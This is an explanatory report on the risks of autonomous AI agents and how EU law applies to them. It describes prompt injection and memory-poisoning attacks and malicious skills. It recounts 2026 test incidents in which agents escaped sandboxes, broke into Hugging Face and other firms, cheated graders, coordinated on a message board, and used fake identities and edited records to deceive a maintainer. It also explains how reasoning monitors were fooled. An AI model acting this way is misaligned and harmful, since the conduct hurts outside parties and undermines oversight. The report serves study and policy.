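In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked an AI assistant to book him into a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew, who was also fourth on a waiting list, asked if the assistant could move him to the top. According to the exchange reprinted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the assistant discovered that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation and tested this on the person in first place. The cancellation "actually went through", which moved Andrew up to third. When he asked the assistant to put the stranger back, it replied that it could not, Information Age reported.

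Andrew had asked a question that a receptionist would have answered with a yes or no. The assistant instead tested the answer on the live system, and the test itself caused the harm. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, issued a notice the next day. ASD (2026) treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

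Irreversible actions and unwanted methods are separate problems with different remedies. A confirmation request would have caught the cancellation if it had said plainly that another customer would lose a place. Clearer instructions might also have helped, but nobody can list in advance every unacceptable way of getting into a gym class. The loss was small, but it fell on someone who had no dealings with the agent and could not have guarded against it. Axios discussed the episode alongside laboratory tests in which agents had turned to hacking and deception.

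An OpenClaw agent apparently did something comparable earlier in the year. It submitted a small code improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the account ran on OpenClaw and took the post as a sign of its autonomy. An instruction from the owner could have produced the same post, with the same result for Shambaugh, so this is weaker evidence than the gym case that agents choose unwanted methods.

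A chatbot can also follow the wording of a request and miss its purpose. But without tools, it could only have told Andrew how to look for a flaw, and he would have had to decide whether to use it.

### Prompt injection

When OpenClaw announced version 2.0 in August 2026, its first example of a useful agent was one that watches a parent's inbox for emails from their children's school and sends the parent a Telegram message when homework is due. To do this, the agent has to read incoming email, which can come from anyone.

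Suppose a parent uses OpenClaw to handle email, and a stranger sends a message that looks like a school notice but contains an instruction to forward the family's tax return. OpenClaw passes the email to the model along with the parent's instructions, and the model has no reliable way to tell the two apart. If it follows the stranger's instruction, it can find the file and send it, because it can read the disk and send messages.

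Security researchers call this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to act on the outside world the "lethal trifecta". Li and colleagues argue that it changes the nature of the problem, because the stranger can in effect use the parent's permissions. A chatbot has the same underlying weakness, so the hidden text may distort its summary if the parent pastes the same email into a chat window. But a chatbot without tools cannot send the tax return anywhere.

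Memory can prolong an attack. If the stranger's text leads the agent to save a false instruction in MEMORY.md, the program loads that instruction every time it starts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an experiment, MINJA, in which researchers planted entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. The damage may come weeks later in an unrelated session, which makes it hard to trace.

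The security company Trail of Bits tested Comet, Perplexity's commercial browser assistant, and found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private data from a user's Gmail account. This was a security test rather than a real theft, but it involved the same elements as the school email.

OpenClaw's developers accept that outsiders can manipulate the model. Their documentation recommends deciding first who may message the agent, then what the agent may access, and relying on the model last. Restricting who may message the agent does little for the parent in the example, who wants it to read email from outside. The developers also close reports of prompt injection that gets past no other control, because they don't consider this a vulnerability. That may be a sensible way to sort bug reports.

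### Excessive permissions

The damage from any of these failures depends on what the agent can access and whether a person has to approve its actions first. Sources differ on whether OpenClaw asks for approval. Li and colleagues describe a system meant to ask before risky actions, and cite a Microsoft assessment that most users choose "allow always" for convenience. OpenClaw's current documentation states that, by design, commands run without approval prompts by default for a single trusted owner. The default may have changed since the spring. By either account, most owners do not approve individual commands.

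Owners who wanted to approve each command could not always rely on the approval prompt. Li and colleagues list four flaws that let a command bypass it because the software checked one version of the command and ran another.

OpenClaw's developers built it for one trusted person per agent, and everyone who can message an agent shares its powers. In *Agents of Chaos*, a test that attracted attention in February, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found what Steinberger, on OpenClaw's blog, calls "ugly failures". He objects that the researchers switched off the guardrails, gave the agents broad powers and used no sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can touch), then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He has a point about the guardrails, but his objection is less convincing on sandboxing, because he tells groups and companies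 to turn it on, which implies that it is not on by default.

Some owners also left their agents open to the internet, either by choice or through a setup mistake. Li and colleagues cite reports from late March that attackers could take over more than 15,000 copies through known flaws.

The developers have fixed many bugs since then. Steinberger counts 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which his team published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. A later audit by Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The developers repaired all those they could act on. One recurring fault was that permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next. This record is encouraging about ordinary bugs but less relevant to prompt injection, which can work even on software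 without such bugs.

A chatbot without tools has few permissions to abuse beyond the contents of the conversation.

### Harmful add-ons

In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. That February, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious; later counts of malicious skills reached 1,184. In the main campaign, which researchers named ClawHavoc, a skill showed a fake error message, and users who followed the instructions to fix it installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A harmless-looking weather skill stole the digital keys that the agent used for other services. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills in June, including two that stole data from Macs.

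Screening is difficult because a skill can do harm through plain English instructions to the model, leaving no malicious code for a virus scanner to find. Trail of Bits bypassed ClawHub's detector and four other scanners. Steinberger reports that his team closed more than 700 moderation cases in a month, and that about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose work the detector had wrongly flagged. Making the detector strict enough to catch more malicious skills would presumably lead to more of these appeals.

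Web browsers and chatbots that accept plug-ins have a similar problem. An OpenClaw skill is more dangerous than most add-ons because it can use the agent's access to the whole computer.

### Agents affecting one another

When several agents share one OpenClaw installation, any agent outside a sandbox can by default read all the other agents' sessions, including transcripts of other users' conversations, and send messages to them. Agents with the messaging tool can also send messages across different chat services by default. An instruction planted in one agent could therefore spread to the others. The developers treat each installation as a single zone of trust and tell people who do not trust each other to run separate installations.

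Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, could spread an attack more widely. One post could reach many agents, and any that saved it to memory would carry it into later sessions. Li and colleagues describe this as a possibility and know of only one empirical study of it. In the closest documented event, an exposed database at Moltbook let anyone take control of any agent on the site. That was a different kind of failure, because the agents shared a weakness and did not have to infect one another.

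There is less evidence on multi-agent risks than on the other mechanisms. Chu sorted 116 security papers by the part of the system under attack and how slowly the attack unfolds. Slow attacks on groups of agents, their suppliers and their governance made up 6.3% of the entries. A legislator who wanted to regulate multi-agent risks would have little research to draw on, and the policy documents in MIT's map neglect these risks too. Ordinary chatbots can also pass bad information to one another, but only when a person or another program carries it between them.

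### ASTELD: six axes instead of one score

An autonomy level alone would miss most of these differences. Li and colleagues classify agent platforms on six axes, whose initials spell ASTELD.

| Axis | OpenClaw's category | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A1, single program | The part that handles outside text is not separated from the part that runs commands |
| Security posture | S2 of 4, reactive | Patches and approval prompts, with little built-in isolation |
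| Tool integration | T2, marketplace | Owners install skills that strangers wrote |
| Execution | E1, single-agent loop | One agent takes one step after another |
| Level of autonomy | L2/L4 of 5 | Meant to seek approval for each action, but many users let it complete whole goals |
| Deployment | D1, local | Runs on the owner's device, with access to local files |

At L4 on the autonomy scale Li and colleagues use, an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from start to finish. These levels differ from those of Feng and colleagues, despite the similar labels. Li and colleagues assign categories by a platform's default or most typical use, so the default in OpenClaw's current documentation would arguably put it at L4 alone.

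Like OpenClaw, the older agent platform AutoGPT is at L4, with reactive security and a marketplace for tools, but it runs on a server that the user manages. A successful prompt injection there reaches whatever is on the server, whereas on a personal laptop it may reach saved passwords and family documents. A single autonomy score would miss this difference because it would rate both platforms the same. The extra axes also suggest different remedies, since vetting skills does not stop an agent from running with its owner's full privileges.

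The paper's general conclusions are less well supported. Li and colleagues compared eight platforms and observed that local ones tend to have weaker security, but OpenClaw is the only local platform of the eight, so the pattern rests on one example. The profile also leaves out how a particular person uses the product, so an OpenClaw agent with a spare email account gets the same six codes as one with its owner's bank login.

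### Who could have prevented each harm

| Harm | Who was well placed to prevent it | How |
|---|---|---|
| 500 unwanted messages | Agent developer | A default limit on repeated messages |
| Stranger removed from the gym waiting list | Supplier of the booking software; agent developer | Check who is cancelling; ask the user before changing another person's booking |
| Blog post attacking a maintainer | The agent's owner, as deployer and user | Require approval before the agent publishes anything |
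| Gmail data exposed in the Comet test | Agent developer | Ask the user before private data leaves the account |
| Takeover of agents open to the internet | Agent developer; deployer | Safer network defaults; keep the agent off the public internet |
| Theft through malicious skills | Add-on author; marketplace operator | Do not write them; check authors and skills before listing |
| Instructions spreading between agents | Deployer; agent developer | Separate installations; switch off contact between agents by default |

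The user's share of responsibility looks larger on paper than it is in practice. In a company, a deployer with technical staff can set permissions for everyone else, but the owner of a personal agent is both deployer and user, and may not know what a sandbox is. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice is sound, but it would rule out many of the tasks people install OpenClaw for, such as reading their email.

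Default settings are the developer's strongest tool because many owners never change them. Their effect is limited in open-source software, since anyone can remove a safeguard from their own copy. The people who wrote the ClawHavoc skills meant to steal, so in practice the marketplace has to prevent such attacks.

Model developers can also help prevent harm, although they don't control OpenClaw's settings or the gym's software. A model trained to stop before cancelling a stranger's booking would have prevented the cancellation even with the flaw in place. Who should pay when prevention fails depends on the law as well as on who could have prevented the harm.

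## The July 2026 test incidents: agents that acted against outside parties

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside organisations or people during tests. All were cybersecurity tests, which developers and outside evaluators run to find out how much damage a model could do. In a common type, called capture-the-flag, the agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in commercial products, because they would hide what the model can do.

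These testers asked for an attack, but only on targets built for that purpose, whereas the man who wanted a gym class never asked his assistant to attack the booking system.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff found the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was behind it. They first tried to use commercial language models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a victim's logs from an attacker's commands. The staff then used a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

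Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software flaws to retrieve a flag. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. They reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in an internal service for installing software, and used the same service as a message board. Some then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the tasks.

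The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials, and the company had to rebuild the affected machines. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also got into four accounts on other services, using login details that were already exposed online.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks the agents could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right flag by cheating but wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it too, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

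The message board also provides evidence about multi-agent risks, of which the OpenClaw case offered little. One agent stopped because Hugging Face was outside its task, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop a transfer of private data. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded only its hesitation. This gives some support to the view that interaction between agents causes failures that single-agent audits would miss, although OpenAI also blames faults in the individual agents, such as a tendency to cheat and to persist with impossible tasks.

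OpenAI missed early signs. One of its teams saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not understand what was happening, and the tests resumed. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation. The company found that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in tests or reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

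### Anthropic, Meta and a shared testing company

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. Anthropic had given the models capture-the-flag tasks and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

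Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

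In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed that everything they could reach was simulated. Six weeks later, it revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. When researchers showed copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the context, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. When the researchers re-ran the internal model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance in the original incident. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January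 2026, which its first search had missed.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and then added software that blocks escape attempts before they run. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also asks outside testers to keep test systems off the internet by default and to confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should set boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The prompts in the earlier tests had only stated, incorrectly, that there was no internet access.

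Meta has disclosed much less. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the internet, broken into a company and changed its internal systems. On 5 August, Meta confirmed a breach and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement that Willison quotes. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular notified the affected company, but eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that Meta had not named the company or disclosed whether the breach exposed any data. There is therefore no account from the victim to compare with Meta's. Meta promised a report, and Irregular said it was preparing guidance on running such tests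 safely.

The same fault at one supplier therefore exposed tests by two developers. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open. Reed and colleagues had warned of risks that appear only when parts from different suppliers interact, but either company could have found this problem by checking the connection before the tests.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. They also switched off the developers' filters, and did not tell the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people.

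AISI counted 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files directly, and tried to plant hidden instructions for AI coding tools. One agent left public notes on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

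The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They informed GitHub, the users involved and other affected parties. AISI has found no harm from the incidents, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

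AISI lists several causes, including an error in the task prompt that sometimes led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the test. The institute also admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks to confirm that each task has an intended solution.

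### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which raised the possibility that it attacked because it mistook them for part of the exercise. In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) alongside a technical paper that tested this possibility.

When an agent works on a long task, software condenses its earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the internet was live. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation, where it could not reach anyone. Separately, they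 asked it whether an attack would harm real people and whether it was within the scope of the test.

With about four added facts about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 facts. The researchers then added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition worked far better than the facts, though a 12% failure rate is high for such a plain order.

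Another possible explanation for the result is that Mythos 5 detected that the replay was a simulation, in which its attack would harm nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, because it recognised the simulation too often. They still advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour in a recognised simulation as evidence of an alignment failure, since some models also state that they are in a simulation when they are not, as Mythos 5 did in July.

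The model's arguments were also poor. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes had been random, some would probably have favoured the opposite conclusion.

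Anthropic had found something similar when it replayed the malicious package incident. Clearer evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not much change what it did. In Anthropic's replay it stopped once the evidence was unambiguous, but in AISI's it attacked even when the summary stated that the maintainer was real. The difference may be because AISI's edited summaries still contained earlier statements that contradicted the additions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

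Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, possibly in part because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models.

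Biased reasoning makes it harder to monitor agents by reading their reasoning, as OpenAI now does more widely. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught it.

### Frequency outside tests

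Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 21% of its runs at AISI, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Neither figure is an estimate for agents in ordinary use, because AISI had asked for an attack, removed the filters and allowed internet access, and some of the tasks looked impossible. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Both companies ran these checks afterwards, when they already knew what to look for.

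Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 without the usual filters to members of an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. So these customers run the model in conditions closer to AISI's test conditions than typical Claude users do.

Similar behaviour could be common in ordinary use even if few cases are reported. Anthropic's January incident came to light only in August, and the two companies Anthropic reached in July did not know that an agent had broken in. Someone whose agent causes damage elsewhere may not check its logs, and the victim may not be able to tell that the intruder was an agent.

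Harmful behavior hasn't steadily risen or fallen in newer models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later Claude models. But UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The incidents are strong evidence that agents can act against outside parties without being told to. Agents worked for hours against targets nobody had assigned, and in one case deceived real people without instruction. The Delphi study's panel gave its ratings in 2025, before the incidents happened.

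### Reporting duties

In their first disclosures, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI said they were publishing so that others could learn from the incidents. None cited a law requiring it. The dates show how much depended on each organisation's choices.

| Tester | First known intrusion or attempt | Who found it | Affected parties told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
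| Anthropic | January 2026 | Anthropic | 27 July for the first three cases | 30 July; 9 September for the fourth case |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Date not disclosed | 5 August, after a press report |
| AISI | 25 July 2026 | Project maintainer and AISI | Before 4 August | 4 August |

The clearest legal duty to notify people may have fallen on the victims, because data breach laws commonly place it on whoever holds the data. Hugging Face wrote that it would contact any affected partners or customers "as required". Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the UK's data regulator has since made enquiries of all four testers. The EU AI Act and California's law on frontier models also require developers to report some serious incidents. Both laws define such incidents largely by the resulting harm, and it is unclear whether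 any of the July cases qualified.

Voluntary disclosure produced a lot of useful detail, and OpenAI's announcement led directly to Anthropic's search, but each organisation could decide what to leave out. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, other AI executives were demanding more information (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). A legal deadline alone would not have been enough, because Anthropic's first explanation was prompt but turned out to be wrong about the cause. A reporting rule would need to require both an early notice and a follow-up.

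### Calls for rules

Some of the calls for regulation came from the companies responsible. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would welcome safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the pace of development needed to slow down. Both statements appear in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. In August, Anthropic had called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace of development.

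A requirement to keep tests off the internet and monitor them live would probably have prevented the cases at Anthropic and Meta, and at least limited the one at AISI. It might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a closed environment. Slower development would give researchers more time to understand biased reasoning, but it would not close a connection left open by mistake.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in OpenAI's July statement that safety depends on open collaboration and on giving every defender broad access to AI. Commercial safeguards had just blocked his own staff's investigation, so he had reason to worry about rules that would make those safeguards stricter for everyone.

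Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, told the International Bar Association that governments lack the technical expertise to hold developers to account. AISI's case suggests that expertise is not enough, since AISI is a specialist government body and still left internet access open without monitoring designed to watch the agents.

New rules would also have to apply before a model reaches the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. A law that applies only when a company puts a product on the market might not have covered it.

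## The EU AI Act applied to agents

The EU's AI Act is the most comprehensive binding law on AI. Most of its duties start only when a company puts a system or model on the EU market. The Act has no legal category for agents, and neither do the draft technical standards that will support it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate choice by lawmakers, who defined AI systems by function so that they would not have to amend the law for every new design.

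The Act can apply to an agent in two ways. The agent's intended use can make it a high-risk AI system, which creates duties for the company that developed the agent and the organisation that deploys it. The model inside the agent can also be a general-purpose AI model, which creates separate duties for the company that trained it. When HubSpot builds an agent on an OpenAI model, HubSpot is responsible for the agent and OpenAI is responsible for the model. The Act calls developers "providers". Its definition of "deployer" excludes people who use an agent for purely personal purposes.

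### The high-risk category

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Lyon booking agent easily meets this definition, but meeting it creates few duties by itself. The agent's developer must not market it for any of nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring, and must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

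Most other duties apply only if an agent is classed as high-risk. An agent that is not part of a regulated product is classed as high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, exam scoring and credit checks.

| Provision | Developer of a high-risk agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Articles 9 and 27) | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the agent's life | Public bodies, and firms that use AI for credit or insurance decisions, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before use |
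| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Build the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it | Give the job of oversight to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and state the accuracy in the instructions | Follow the instructions |
| Monitoring (Articles 12, 26 and 73) | Make the agent keep logs; report serious incidents | Monitor the agent, keep its logs, and suspend it if a risk appears |
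| Supply chain (Article 25) | Help a company that turns the agent to a high-risk use, unless the developer has ruled such uses out | Take on the developer's duties after changing the agent's purpose to a high-risk one |

Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. The limit for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7%. No regulator has to approve an agent before it goes on sale. Developers mostly assess their own compliance, including whether their agent is high-risk.

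### A recruitment agent and a general assistant

An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails is clearly high-risk even before it is used, because Annex III covers recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The developer must document and test the agent and build in a way to stop it. The employer that buys it must have a competent person oversee it and must tell applicants about it. A rejected applicant can ask what part the agent played in the decision.

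The developer has few ways to avoid the high-risk classification. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. An agent that only looks for free interview slots might qualify, but one that ranks people almost certainly would not, because the exception does not cover systems that profile individuals. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on classification under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, so having a recruiter approve every shortlist would not help. Splitting the work among several agents would not help either if Enzai, a company that sells AI governance software, is right that the guidelines treat agents working towards one high-risk decision as a single system.

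Now suppose a manager at another company uses a general AI assistant for email and documents, and asks it to read and rank job applications. The applicants face much the same risk as before, but how the Act treats the assistant depends on what its developer wrote about it months earlier.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An assistant would therefore be high-risk if its advertisements showed it sorting CVs, whatever its terms of service said about hiring, but not if its developer consistently ruled out hiring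 decisions. Many products probably fall between these cases, with marketing that promises help with any office task and terms that forbid a few of them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

If the developer's exclusion holds, responsibility may pass to the manager's employer. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. It is unclear whether one typed request changes a system's purpose. If it does, the employer would need technical documentation for a product whose inner workings it has never seen. A 2026 amendment to the article requires the original developer to help by sharing documentation and known failure modes and by giving access for testing. But the developer does not have to help if it "clearly specified" that nobody should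 adapt the system for high-risk use, and a developer that wanted to keep its assistant out of the high-risk category would have specified this. The employer would then have duties it could not fulfil. If the request does not change the purpose, nobody has high-risk duties for the ranking, although data protection law still applies.

Classification by intended use works well for single-purpose products but badly for those sold to do any job. Some narrower agents are also hard to classify. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues note that an agent for on-the-job training may or may not fall under "educational or vocational training". They also cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. Lawmakers had not yet settled the Act's text at the time, so the share may be lower now.

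### Duties on the model

Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it and give companies that build on it a "good understanding" of what it can and cannot do. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models from theft.

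These duties do not depend on intended use, so they cover the models behind both the Lyon agent and the recruitment agent. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes the duties in detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from more than a thousand stakeholders. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. Signing has a legal benefit, since regulators presume that a company following the Code meets the corresponding duties in the Act.

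The Code is more specific about agents than the Act. Its signatories must assess every model with systemic risk for four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, in which a model escapes effective human oversight

They must test the model with the kinds of tools it would have inside an agent and consider whether it might collude with other AI systems. They then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and must hold the model back if it is not. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of cyber offence, which is roughly the kind of test the Code requires.

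The Code also addresses a weakness behind that incident, OpenAI's failure to act on early warning signs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This should at least make clear who must act on a warning, though it does not ensure that the warning reaches them.

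The Code lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and tools to monitor incidents, but does not make any of them compulsory. Signatories choose the measures they consider appropriate and justify the choice. Gardhouse and colleagues think most of these measures are better suited to handling a single harmful request than an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy over a long task. The model developer also cannot test every tool that a deployer might later connect.

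### Regulatory fit and scope

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's main difficulty with agents is fit (whether its duties reduce the risk) rather than scope (whether it applies to them). Two of them, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), write in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice.

Accuracy is hard to measure when a task has no right answer to check against. A developer can state how often a camera system misreads number plates, but not how often an agent wrongly shortlists job applicants or, in the example Gardhouse and colleagues use, wrongly divides up limited housing assistance. They consider robustness a better measure because it concerns how stable the agent's behaviour is when conditions change. But the Act's examples of robustness are backups and fail-safe plans, which help when a component breaks but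 do little about an agent that pursues the wrong goal while working normally.

Human oversight has a similar problem. Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", but no such state exists once a recruitment agent has emailed two hundred rejections. Gardhouse and colleagues add that developers must design oversight measures but that deployers have no clear duty to implement them. This reading is debatable because deployers must follow the instructions for use, and a developer could include an approval step in them. The quality of oversight would then depend largely on how carefully the developer wrote the instructions.

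These difficulties arise because the law is written for a single artefact, assessed at a particular time, with known people responsible for it.

The assumption of a single artefact fails most clearly when an agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. They also cite pricing programs at German petrol stations that learned, by interacting with one another, to keep margins high. The Act partly allows for such cases, because an "AI system" can include tools and several agents, and the robustness duty refers to interaction with other systems. A company that sells a recruitment agent with a fixed set of tools can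 describe the artefact well enough, but this is much harder for an agent whose owner adds a new skill every week.

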